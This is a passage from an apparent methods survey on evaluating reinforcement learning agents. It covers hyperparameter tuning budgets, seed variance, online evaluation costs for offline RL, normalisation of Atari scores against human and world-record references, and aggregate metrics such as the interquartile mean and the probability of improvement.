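Omi and colleagues compared the spread across hyperparameter configurations with the spread across seeds for 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, dividing each standard deviation by the mean. The spread across configurations was larger in 92% of the pairs, or 83% after they removed outliers. Running ten seeds of a single configuration therefore usually measures only the smaller source of variation.

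The 92% probably exaggerates the difference. Each trial was a single run, so the spread across configurations includes variation between seeds. The search ranges were also very wide, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, and wider ranges include more bad configurations. The team measured variation between seeds by rerunning a configuration near the top of each search, which probably understates it, because Eimer and colleagues found that middling configurations vary more between seeds than the best ones.

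Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running each configuration once is therefore a poor way to choose between good ones, and the top trial may have come first by luck. Omi and colleagues instead average the best quarter of trials for each algorithm and dataset. As a check, they also trained the configuration at the 95th percentile of each search on five seeds. The two methods gave nearly identical overall scores and similar rankings.

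On the robot and maze datasets, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. The study measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they order every pair of algorithms the same way and −1 if they reverse every pair. With ten algorithms there are 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.6 means the two rankings order nine pairs differently. Agreement with the ranking after the full search was still improving after the scores had levelled off, so a researcher who stops tuning at that point may have good policies but pick the wrong algorithm as the best.

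Atari showed the opposite pattern. The ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising throughout the search.

Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Even that is far more than trying three learning rates, and 50 trials for each of ten algorithms on 57 datasets would take 28,500 runs. The same number of trials would often be impractical for agents that learn from millions of steps of play, because training them takes more compute than offline training.

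### Scores on tuning seeds and new seeds

Eimer and colleagues measured how much of a tuned score is retained on seeds not used for tuning. They first varied the hyperparameters of PPO, SAC and DQN one at a time on simple control, grid-world and robot tasks, with five seeds per value. Nearly every hyperparameter mattered, with the worst value scoring within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually had most of the influence, but which ones varied by task.

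They then tuned all 11 chosen hyperparameters of PPO on Acrobot with a budget of ten full training runs, and repeated the whole search five times. The methods included random search and DEHB, which tries many configurations in short runs and continues only the promising ones. The table shows the average cost, which is the negative of the return, so lower is better. An Acrobot episode stops after 500 steps, and a cost near 500 means the agent has barely learned anything.

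| Seeds per configuration in tuning | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

The random search results look like ordinary selection bias. The configuration chosen with one tuning seed did much worse on new seeds, but the gap disappeared with ten tuning seeds. A paper that reported the tuning score of 78 for its own method but ran a baseline on new seeds would give its method a large unfair advantage.

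The DEHB results are harder to explain. Configurations averaged 156 over ten tuning seeds but 465 on new ones, and luck alone is very unlikely to produce such a drop in performance across ten runs. Eimer and colleagues treat this as overfitting to the tuning seeds, but some other difference between the tuning and test procedures may have contributed.

DEHB did better in their larger experiment, which tested whether automatic tools could match careful hand-tuning. They tuned PPO on three simulated-robot tasks, and IDAAC, a PPO-based algorithm, on three Procgen games. Each tool had a budget of 16 or 64 full training runs. They repeated every search three times and tested the best settings from each on ten new seeds. With 64 runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.0 on both benchmarks, against 1.3 for the published settings. IDAAC's developers had used 810 runs to find its published settings. Random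 search did worse than the published settings at both budgets, and on the robot tasks the larger budget only made it overfit the tuning seeds.

Three searches on six tasks are too few to rank the tools precisely, but they show that a baseline doesn't need hundreds of runs to get a respectable configuration. This weakens the excuse that tuning baselines takes too much compute.

### Measuring sensitivity

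Two algorithms can reach the same score with very different amounts of tuning. Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's *hyperparameter sensitivity* as how much better it performs when tuned separately for each task than with the best single configuration for all tasks.

They first put the tasks on a common scale. For each task they pool the scores of all the algorithms and configurations tested, then rescale them so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. If Γ(ω, e, h) is the rescaled average score of algorithm ω on task e with configuration h, and E is the set of tasks, the sensitivity is

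Φ(ω) = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(ω, e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(ω, e, h)

The first term is the average score when each task uses its own best configuration, and the second is the highest average score that a single configuration achieves across all tasks. Suppose configuration A scores 0.9 on Half-Cheetah and 0.3 on Swimmer, B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and C scores 0.7 on both. Tuning per task gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single configuration is C, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.7 = 0.15.

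The team applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale some quantity inside the algorithm, which researchers often expect to make tuning easier. They tested 625 configurations, covering five values for each of four hyperparameters, on five simulated-robot tasks. They ran each configuration 200 times per algorithm and task, for a total of over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 GPU-years.

None of the variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the *advantage*, the A in PPO's clipping rule, raised the per-task score, but they also raised sensitivity. For two of them, sensitivity rose more than performance, so PPO with a single shared configuration did better without them. Tuning on each task would have made these two look like improvements. Rescaling the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too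 wide to tell.

A second measure is the number of hyperparameters a user has to tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some variants reached that level with three of the four hyperparameters tuned, while others kept improving almost linearly as more were tuned.

Both measures depend on the tasks and the search grid, and easy tasks make any algorithm look less sensitive. Adkins and colleagues also dropped configurations whose training broke down in more than 10% of runs and ignored the broken runs of the rest, which makes algorithms that occasionally fail look better. Running only a few seeds per configuration would inflate the sensitivity, because the first term takes a maximum separately on each task, so chance raises it more than the second. This hardly matters with 200 runs, but few other teams can do that many.

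JumpStart used a measure that needs less computation, the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the trial scores. For most algorithms, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the total correlation. Learning rate ranked first for every algorithm on Atari. On the robot and maze datasets, another hyperparameter often ranked first, such as the discount factor for BCQ. The method can miss important hyperparameters, because the correlation can be close to zero when a middle value is best and both extremes are bad.

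### Whether good settings transfer

Most researchers copy hyperparameters from an earlier paper, or tune them on a few games and use the result for the rest. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested when this works, using two Atari 100k agents, DER and a version of DrQ. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter on 26 games, with five seeds each. They trained the agents both for the usual 100,000 steps and for 40 million frames, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

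For each hyperparameter, they ranked the tested values in each setting, treating values as tied if their spreads overlapped. They then calculated the gap between each value's best and worst rank, as a share of the largest possible gap, and averaged these shares over the values. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

Good hyperparameter values mostly transferred between the two agents, with every score below 0.5, but mostly didn't transfer between short and long training. Even epsilon, the small constant that prevents division by zero in the optimiser, was among the settings that most needed retuning. Values transferred least well between games, where scores were highest. For example, the best batch sizes on Kangaroo were among the worst on Gopher.

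Comparing only two rankings, as for the two agents, gives a score between about 0.33 and 0.5 even if the rankings are unrelated, so a score below 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer. Comparing unrelated rankings from 26 games gives a score near 1, because almost every value will come first in some game and last in another. The higher score across games therefore partly reflects the larger number of rankings. Comparing the scores for agents and training lengths is fairer, since both involve two rankings. The Kangaroo and Gopher results show the disagreement between games directly.

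Omi and colleagues had more success with the modest aim of finding good starting settings. They took the top 10% of trials from each of a group of environments and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 held-out environments, the new defaults raised the interquartile mean for six algorithms from 0.47, with the library's defaults, to 0.70. Full tuning on each environment gave 0.93. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task.

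### The hidden cost of tuning offline methods

Offline reinforcement learning is meant for situations where trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous, such as controlling machinery. Researchers nevertheless often tune offline algorithms by training many policies, testing each one in the simulator and reporting the best result. The reported score then depends on the kind of testing that offline methods are supposed to avoid.

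Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, asked how rankings would change if a user could test only a few policies. They call the number of policies tested live the *online evaluation budget*. If a search has produced N policies with scores V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V_N, and the user tests b of them chosen at random, the expected best score is

Σᵢ Vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ]

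The term in brackets is the probability that the best of the b policies is number i. With three policies scoring 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the expected best is 2,000 for one test, 2,444 for two and 2,667 for three. The last figure is below 3,000 because the same policy can be drawn more than once. The formula uses only the scores from the original search, so it needs no extra training.

They applied the formula to published results on Hopper. PLAS, CRR and BREMEN are other offline algorithms.

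| Algorithm | Configurations tried | 1 test | 3 tests | 8 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1794 | 2179 | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1773 | 2072 | 2391 | 2832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1475 | 1996 | 2316 | – |
| CRR | 12 | 1013 | 1477 | 1636 | – |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1318 | 1691 | – |

Behaviour cloning is the better choice for a user who can test up to four policies, although a conventional table would show CQL as the clear winner, with 2832 against 2179 for behaviour cloning. CRR beats BREMEN when few policies can be tested but loses to it when eight can. CQL also benefited from a larger search, which covered ten times as many configurations as the search for behaviour cloning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore gave behaviour cloning and two offline algorithms equal search budgets in simulations of energy management, finance and industrial control. Behaviour cloning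 was still competitive when few live tests were available.

In principle, a user could choose a policy without live tests by estimating each candidate's value from the dataset. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several ways of doing this, and none was best in every case. Picking policies at random was sometimes as good, especially when only a few could be tested live.

Counting policies understates the real cost, because the formula assumes that the user learns each policy's true average return. One episode gives only a noisy estimate of it. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count test episodes instead, in this procedure:

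1. Draw 20 configurations at random from the method's search range, train a policy with each, and record its scores over many episodes.
2. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm, which balances retesting the apparent leader against trying the others, chooses the policy for each test.
3. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
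4. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average against the number of episodes.

The resulting curve shows how much live testing an algorithm needs before it performs well. An algorithm that produces one excellent policy and seven bad ones will have a lower curve at first than an algorithm that produces eight decent policies.

By this standard, JumpStart allows a lot of live testing. Its 200 trials with 100 test episodes each add up to 20,000 live episodes for one algorithm on one dataset. On a MuJoCo walking task with 1,000-step episodes, that could reach 20 million steps, twenty times what Tanaka and Mahmood used to train SAC from scratch. JumpStart's scores show what offline algorithms can achieve after heavy tuning in a simulator, so they are a poor guide for users without one. Omi and colleagues reply that live testing isn't always the main expense, since training a modern policy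 with billions of parameters can cost more than evaluating it. That is a reasonable defence when live testing is cheap, but many users choose offline learning because live testing is expensive for them.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The simplest rule is to give every algorithm the same tuning budget. Eimer and colleagues recommend this for a new method and its baselines, along with search spaces of comparable scope and testing on seeds not used for tuning. A team that reuses published settings should say where they came from and how the original developers found them. These practices remove the most obvious unfairness, comparing a carefully tuned new method with a baseline at its default settings.

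Equal tuning budgets are hard to define. In JumpStart, one algorithm had 12 hyperparameters to tune and another had six, so 200 trials covered the larger space less thoroughly. That seems fair, because users also have to deal with the extra complexity. A less visible problem is that researchers know where their own method works and can give it a narrow range around good values, while giving the baseline a wide and mostly useless one. Equal numbers of trials don't correct for this. The ranking can also change with the size of the shared budget, as it did on JumpStart's robot datasets, so a comparison at ten trials may not hold at 100.

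Another option is to use one configuration for all tasks, as Hessel and colleagues did for Rainbow. This greatly reduces selection bias, because averaging over 57 games before choosing a configuration partly cancels the luck in the scores. It also resembles the situation of someone with a new problem and no time to tune. The objection is that a shared configuration understates what an algorithm can do. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single configuration will perform well in every environment. Scores from a shared configuration and from tuning on each task measure different things, and a paper can report both from the same set of trials, as Adkins and colleagues do.

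Kurenkov and Kolesnikov favour publishing the results of the whole search as a curve, so that readers can look up the result for their own budget. Omi and colleagues went further by releasing every policy with its score and hyperparameters. Of these remedies, publishing the search offers the most benefit for the extra effort, since the team has already run the trials, but it works only if every trial is included. If a researcher uses a hundred informal experiments to choose a promising range and then reports only a random search within it, the curve will make the method look easy to tune, and readers will not learn of the earlier experiments from the paper.

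Jackson and colleagues go furthest by treating tuning as part of the algorithm. They define an offline method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same on every dataset. A team that changes the ranges for each task is therefore proposing a different method each time. This definition makes comparisons much clearer because it leaves no doubt about what the baseline is. It suits anyone choosing an algorithm to use, who will have to tune it anyway, but is less suited to studying one idea, such as PPO's clipping rule, because a poor choice of range can make a good idea look bad.

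If tuning is part of the algorithm, the experimenter should repeat the whole search several times, for the reason Agarwal and colleagues gave about keeping the best of N agents. Eimer and colleagues repeated theirs three to five times. For slow agents, this takes a prohibitive amount of compute. At Rainbow's five GPU-days per run, five repeats of a 50-trial search on a single Atari game would take 1,250 GPU-days, almost as much as the usual five runs on all 57 games. Three repeats of a 16-trial search would take 240.

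## Normalised and raw scores

A raw score is an agent's average return on a task, measured in that task's own points, so raw scores from different games are not comparable. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives score ranges of −21 to 21 for Pong and 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command. If an agent went from losing every point in Pong to winning every point, its average raw score over the two games would rise by only 21, less than it would from a slightly luckier session of Chopper Command.

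Researchers rescale raw scores before averaging them over games. This rescaling happens after training, unlike reward scaling, which changes how an agent learns.

### The formula

The usual rescaling is

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

Here "score" is the agent's raw score, "random" is the score of a player who chooses actions at random, and "reference" is the score that should count as 1. On Atari the reference is usually a human tester's score, and the result is called the human-normalised score. Papers report it as a fraction or a percentage.

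*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard reference scores for the 26 games of Atari 100k. A random player scores 1.7 in Breakout and 24.9 in Private Eye, while the human tester scores 30.5 and 69,571.3. Thirty extra points therefore raise the normalised score by 30/28.8 = 1.04 in Breakout and by 30/69,546.4 = 0.0004 in Private Eye.

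The formula also makes raw-score gaps of very different sizes look alike. Lu and colleagues retrained DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it, and their scores fell short of the published ones by 1.5 points in Pong and 3,138 points in Private Eye. After normalisation both gaps are about 0.04.

In a comparison between two algorithms, the random score in the numerator cancels out. If algorithms A and B score a and b on each of n games, the difference between their mean normalised scores is

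(1/n) Σ (a − b) / (reference − random)

Normalising therefore weights each game by one divided by the difference between the random player's score and the reference score. With the human reference scores, one point in Breakout counts as much as 1,458 points in Seaquest. This ratio depends on how well one person happened to play the two games.

### When the rule decides the winner

Suppose agent A scores 300 in Breakout and 5,000 in Seaquest, and agent B scores 200 and 40,000. The Seaquest reference scores are 68.4 for a random player and 42,054.7 for the human tester. A's human-normalised scores are 10.36 in Breakout and 0.12 in Seaquest, and B's are 6.89 and 0.95.

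| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | 2,650 | 20,100 | B |
| Mean human-normalised score | 5.24 | 3.92 | A |
| Same, with each game capped at 1 | 0.56 | 0.98 | B |
| Mean score on a scale from the worse agent (0) to the better (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

A has the higher uncapped mean because its 100-point lead in Breakout adds 3.47 to its normalised score, while B's 35,000-point lead in Seaquest adds only 0.83. Both agents play Breakout far better than the tester, and A plays Seaquest very badly. Given the four raw scores, most people would probably call B the better all-round player.

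Capping replaces every normalised score above a limit with the limit itself. The usual version also replaces negative scores with 0:

capped score = max(min(normalised score, 1), 0)

Agent57, a 2020 agent from DeepMind, popularised capping scores at the human reference because the cap draws attention to the games an agent still plays worse than that reference. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the reference on all 57 games, so its capped score is perfect. According to Fan, it loses to MuZero, another DeepMind agent, on the uncapped mean and on the median. A paper could therefore have named either agent the best on Atari, depending on whether it capped the scores.

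A cap at 1 discards all progress above the reference, so it cannot distinguish two agents that both beat the human in every game. A higher cap keeps more information but lets a few games dominate again. In the example, B wins with any cap below about 7.7 and A wins with any cap above it. Flooring scores at 0 also hides how far an agent falls below random play.

The order of averaging and capping can change the reported score. Suppose two runs on one game have normalised scores of 0.2 and 1.8, and the cap is 1. Averaging first and then capping gives 1, while capping each run first gives an average of 0.6. Without a cap, researchers can average runs before or after normalising and get the same result, because the formula only subtracts a constant and divides by another. Papers that cap scores should say at which stage they do it.

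### References taken from algorithms

Bellemare and colleagues proposed normalising Atari scores in 2012. They tried several references and found problems with all of them.

"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" (2013) compares several ways to normalise Atari scores. The simplest divides each score by the absolute value of the random player's score. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, random play scores close to 0, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, where random play earns a fair number of points, none of the paper's learning agents had a normalised score above 1.

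They then normalised scores by the range between the worst and best scores of 37 simple policies, such as always holding the same joystick position. This worked for most games but failed badly on Zaxxon, a shooting game, where the best of these policies scored 2 points. An agent called LSH scored 3,365, or about 1,680 on the normalised scale. Zaxxon alone added about 31 to LSH's average over 55 games, enough to make LSH look far better than the other agents.

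Their third method, *inter-algorithm normalisation*, sets the worst algorithm in the comparison to 0 and the best to 1, so no single game can dominate the average. However, a score of 1 does not show how well the best algorithm plays. One agent scored 1 on Venture, although none of the agents came anywhere near human performance.

Inter-algorithm scores can also change when an algorithm is added. In Asterix, the five learning agents scored between 755 and 987, and one of them, BASS, scored 860, which normalises to 0.45. Adding an agent that scored 10,000 would cut BASS's normalised score to 0.01, though BASS would play no worse. These scores therefore cannot be compared between papers that test different sets of algorithms. Bellemare and colleagues recommended using them only alongside other measures.

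### The human tester

The human reference that most papers use comes from DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper, which compared the agent with a professional games tester on 49 games. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, with the sound off and without pausing or saving. The average score over those episodes counts as 1 on the normalised scale. DeepMind treated 0.75 as human-level, and DQN reached that level on 29 of the 49 games.

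The 2012 paper used a much weaker player, a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game and whose scores were averaged over five episodes. The beginner scored 156 in Seaquest, against 108 for random play. Normalised with these scores, agent A's 5,000 points would be 10,200% of human performance, compared with 12% using the tester's score. Bellemare and colleagues did not intend the beginner's scores as an accurate benchmark of human ability, and they warned that people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring outside knowledge that an agent lacks.

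"Superhuman" on this scale means a higher average score than one tester achieved in short sessions after two hours of practice. That was a reasonable target in 2015, but there are several reasons not to interpret the term more broadly.

Human-normalised Atari scores depend partly on how long the agent is allowed to play. Most papers since DQN let an agent play for up to 30 minutes per episode, six times as long as the human tester who set the baseline. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* estimates that scores in such games are six times higher with a 30-minute limit than with a five-minute one. An agent that played as well as the tester could therefore get a normalised score of 600% in those games.

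Agents also practise for much longer than two hours. Agent57 used 100 billion frames per game, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play. Fan argues that an agent should beat people in learning speed as well as final score before anyone calls it superhuman. The comparison is also unfair to the agent, which starts without knowing what a ball or a ladder is.

The maximum human-normalised score also differs between games. A perfect 21 in Pong is only 1.18, and a perfect 300 in Bowling is about 2.0. In Atlantis, the agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) scored 3.8 million points, a normalised score of 236. Improving at Atlantis can therefore raise an uncapped average much more than playing Pong perfectly.

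A game can also dominate the mean normalised score if the human tester beat random play by only a small margin in points. In James Bond, the tester scored 302.8 and random play 29.0. Agarwal and colleagues found that two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on that game, which takes about 13,700 points. Over the 55 games they used, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as reaching human level on every other game.

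### Human world records

In 2019, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* proposed replacing the tester's scores with human world records, arguing that researchers judge Go and StarCraft programs against champions. It found records for 58 of its 61 games. On a scale where the tester scores 100%, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%.

The choice of scale greatly changes how strong the agents appear. Rainbow's median score was 223% on the tester's scale but is 4.2% on the record scale, and its published scores beat the record in only two games. A retrained Rainbow, tested under stricter conditions such as sticky actions, had a median of 2.6% and beat one record. It beat three records when episodes had no time limit.

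*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports a mean human-normalised score of 9,620% and a median of 1,146% after 200 million frames per game. Its agent beat the human world record in 22 of 57 games. The mean alone does not show that the best human was still ahead in most games.

World records show what is possible, so they leave room to measure improvement. They are a poor measure of typical human ability, because a record is the best game anyone has submitted. An agent's score is an average over many games, so comparing it with a record favours the human, just as reporting only the best seed favours an algorithm. Many records also took hours of play, so in some games an agent limited to 30 minutes cannot reach them however well it plays.

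Normalising by records doesn't remove the problem of extreme scores either. In Fan's review, Agent57 has a mean of 126% on the record scale and Fan and Xiao's agent has 154%, even though Fan and Xiao's agent is below the record in 35 games. The 2019 paper dealt with this problem by capping scores at 200% of the record in games that can go on for ever. Even without a cap, the choice of reference can change a ranking. MuZero's median is much higher than that of Fan and Xiao's agent on the tester's scale but lower on the record scale.

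### Task limits and trained baselines

A task's known score limits make a simple reference for normalisation. On the DeepMind Control Suite, researchers divide the return by its maximum of 1,000, so the result is always between 0 and 1. This maximum doesn't depend on any player's skill and never needs updating.

Normalising by the maximum score works much less well when that maximum is far beyond what anyone normally achieves. In Chopper Command, where the maximum is 999,900, the human tester's 7,387.8 points would become 0.007, and large differences between ordinary agents would nearly disappear. Many tasks, including the MuJoCo running tasks, have no obvious maximum.

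Another option is to compare each score with that of an existing algorithm. Papers on Procgen often divide by PPO's score, because most new methods there build on PPO. Suppose PPO scores 1 in one game and 8 in another, and a new method adds 2 points in each. Its PPO-normalised scores are 3.0 and 1.25, so the game where PPO scores lower contributes more to the average. Agarwal and colleagues found that PPO-normalised scores on Procgen are usually heavy-tailed, with a few very large values that largely determine the mean. They recommend normalising with estimates of each game's minimum and maximum scores instead.

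Normalising by a trained baseline also makes every other score depend on that baseline's random seeds and implementation. If PPO's average in one game is 10% too low because of unlucky seeds, every other method's PPO-normalised score in that game is about 11% too high. The five PPO libraries that Hundal and colleagues compared would each have produced a different scale.

Subtracting the random score can make normalised scores more misleading when the baseline does badly. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced a distributed version of DQN called Gorila, reports scores normalised by both human and DQN performance. In Asterix, with episodes starting from points in human games, DQN scored −0.54% of human performance and Gorila 42.87%. Applying the formula with DQN as the reference gives Gorila about −7,900%, although Gorila was clearly better. The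 paper's table lists 2,670%, so the paper must have used a different calculation for that game.

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a formula that avoids tiny denominators:

relative score = (agent − baseline) / (max(baseline, human) − random)

Dividing by the larger of the baseline and human scores prevents a weak baseline from inflating the result. With B as the baseline, A gains 0.50 in Breakout and loses 0.83 in Seaquest, for an average of −0.17. With A as the baseline, B averages +0.25, so the size of the gap depends on which algorithm is the baseline.

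Baseline-relative scores are suitable for measuring how much one change improves one algorithm. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), for example, scores its agents against both human performance and its own Double DQN (a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of action values). These scores are less suitable for comparing results across papers, because each team runs its own baseline.

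### References that change between papers

The numbers used in the formula have changed over time, including the human tester's scores. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces the scores from the 2015 DQN paper, and several of the tester's scores differ from those now in common use. The table shows how the change affects DQN's published scores.

| Game | DQN's raw score | Tester, 2015 paper | Tester, current list | DQN normalised, 2015 | DQN normalised, current |
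|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 71.8 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 1,707% | 598% |
| Assault | 3,359 | 1,496 | 742 | 246% | 604% |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 1,327% | 1,387% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 42,054.7 | 26% | 12% |

Agent B's 40,000 points in Seaquest are 199% of human performance with the 2015 reference but 95% with the current one. The change of reference also more than doubles the weight of Assault in any average of normalised scores and reduces that of Boxing by almost two thirds.

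Papers also cite different sources for the current numbers. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* takes them from DQN Zoo, DeepMind's collection of DQN-style agents. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* uses a table from a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues. Lu and colleagues say that their list comes from the 2015 paper and matches DQN Zoo's, but the table in the 2015 paper has different values. A citation is therefore not enough to identify the reference scores a paper used, and the safest course is to print them, as Lu and colleagues do.

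The random player has changed too. Bellemare and colleagues had it choose a new action on every frame, and it scored 288 in Asterix and 108 in Seaquest. In the DQN evaluation, it held each action for several frames and scored 210 in Asterix and 68.4 in Seaquest.

Some games have no standard human score. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new relative of PPO with four other algorithms on 40 Atari games. Three of the games, Elevator Action, Carnival and Air Raid, are missing from the usual list, so the team took references from a 2020 paper, which gives human scores of 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000 respectively. These round numbers look more like rough estimates than averages of real play, but the formula uses them in the same way as the tester's measured scores.

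For robot tasks there is usually no human score to compare with, so a trained agent serves as the "expert". Zhang and colleagues used TD3 as the expert on six MuJoCo tasks, taking its scores from the Tianshou library's published results and the random scores from a different paper. They set the random score on Swimmer to 0 because random play achieves so little there. These choices are reasonable, and the one for Swimmer can hardly matter, but a score of 1 means only that an agent matched one library's TD3 results. The new algorithm had an interquartile mean of 0.930, against 0.925 for its closest rival and 0.919 for PPO. With gaps that small, a different expert could easily change the order, because it would change how heavily each task counts.

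In offline reinforcement learning, D4RL provides fixed random and expert returns for each environment. Its successor, Minari, has them only for the datasets it imported from D4RL. Omi and colleagues needed one method for all 114 datasets in JumpStart, so they estimated both returns themselves. They ran a random policy for 100 episodes in each environment and used the average return of the episodes in the dataset as the expert score.

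When scores are normalised against a dataset's average return, the "expert" is whichever agent produced the data, however good or bad. Suppose random play scores 0 on a running task, and one dataset comes from a half-trained agent with an average return of 3,000 and another from a well-trained agent with an average return of 10,000. A policy with a return of 6,000 would score 2.0 if it learned from the first dataset and 0.6 if it learned from the second. This is a sensible way to measure whether offline learning improves on its data, but a poor way to measure how well the robot runs. The scores are also not interchangeable with D4RL's, even when the task has the same name.

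The method also becomes unreliable when the data are hardly better than random play, because the denominator is then close to zero. Omi and colleagues excluded datasets with almost no reward from their analysis, which reduced their Atari collection from 57 to 52.

### What raw scores keep and lose

Raw scores are the measurements themselves, so they avoid all these choices and stay valid when somebody proposes a better reference. Anyone with the raw scores can compute every normalised version in this section, but recovering raw scores from normalised ones requires the exact reference scores. Capped scores and averages over several games cannot be converted back even with those reference scores.

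Raw scores also make errors easier to spot. The PPO paper reported 2,311,815 points in Atlantis, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* pointed out that an agent almost certainly could not reach that total in 30 minutes of play. The longer episodes that Hundal and colleagues later found in OpenAI Baselines probably explain it. The equivalent normalised score is 142, which would not have seemed unusual in a table of Atari results.

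Averages can also hide large differences between retrained and published scores, because higher scores in some games partly cancel out lower scores in others. A per-game table shows which games differ. Lu and colleagues retrained TWISTER, another agent that learns inside a model of the game, and scored 1,817 points in Gopher, against a published 22,234, and 43,675 in Up N Down, against a published 7,068. Part of these differences is probably luck, because they trained one run per game and the Up N Down score varied hugely between test episodes.

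The main weakness of raw scores is that they are hard to interpret. Few readers know whether 4,500 points in Q*bert is a good result (the human tester scored 13,455). A table of 57 games and six algorithms has 342 entries, and different algorithms will lead in different rows. Without a summary, readers tend to look at the few games they know, and authors can draw attention to the games where their algorithm does well.

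Some papers avoid this trade-off by publishing both kinds of score. *Learnable Behavior Control* lists each agent's raw and human-normalised scores for every game, along with the random and human reference scores, so a reader can quickly check the normalisation or redo it with other reference scores.

Even that table contains only averages for each game. Agarwal and colleagues ask researchers to publish the score of every run, and they released all of their own. Per-run scores are needed for the confidence intervals and significance tests described earlier, for caps applied to each run, and for the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues compute over all runs. Publishing them takes trivial effort compared with training, since five runs on 57 games produce 285 numbers per algorithm, plus 114 for the random and human references.

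A "±" in a table of raw scores may show only how much one trained agent's score varies between episodes, not how much a second training run would differ. Lu and colleagues give the standard deviation over 20 test episodes of a single trained agent in their per-game tables, and *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* does the same with 30 episodes.

Publishing raw scores does not make up for differences in how teams test their agents. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQN reaches 70% of human performance in Asterix when episodes begin with a few idle moves, but scores just below random play when they begin from points in human games. Changing the reference scores cannot convert one result into the other, so teams that publish raw scores also need to state the starting conditions, the time limit and whether the environment used sticky actions.

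## Combining scores across many tasks

A team that trains an agent five times on each of 26 games has 130 normalised scores. Papers usually reduce them to one aggregate metric and rank algorithms by it, but the ranking can change with the metric. The invented scores below represent two algorithms, each run twice on four tasks. A score of 1 matches the reference player.

| Task | A, two runs | A, average | B, two runs | B, average |
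|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4, 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8, 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2 |

### Five metrics, two winners

Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, xₘₙ the score of run n on task m, and x̄ₘ the average score on task m.

- The *mean* is (1/M) Σ x̄ₘ. It is 1.58 for A and 0.80 for B.
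- The *median* is the middle value of the task averages, or the average of the middle two when M is even. For A it is (0.6 + 1.2)/2 = 0.90, and for B it is 0.75.
- The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all M × N scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A's eight scores in order are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 2 and 8. The middle four average 0.60. B's IQM is 0.75.
- The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target γ, usually 1: (1/MN) Σ max(γ − xₘₙ, 0). Lower is better. It is 0.43 for A and 0.25 for B.
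- The *probability of improvement* of B over A is the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A on the same task, averaged over tasks: (1/M) Σ P(Bₘ > Aₘ). To estimate it, compare every run of B with every run of A on each task, counting a tie as half a win. B wins 4, 3, 2 and 2 of the four comparisons on the four tasks, which is 11 out of 16, or 0.69.

The mean and the median favour A, while the other three metrics favour B.

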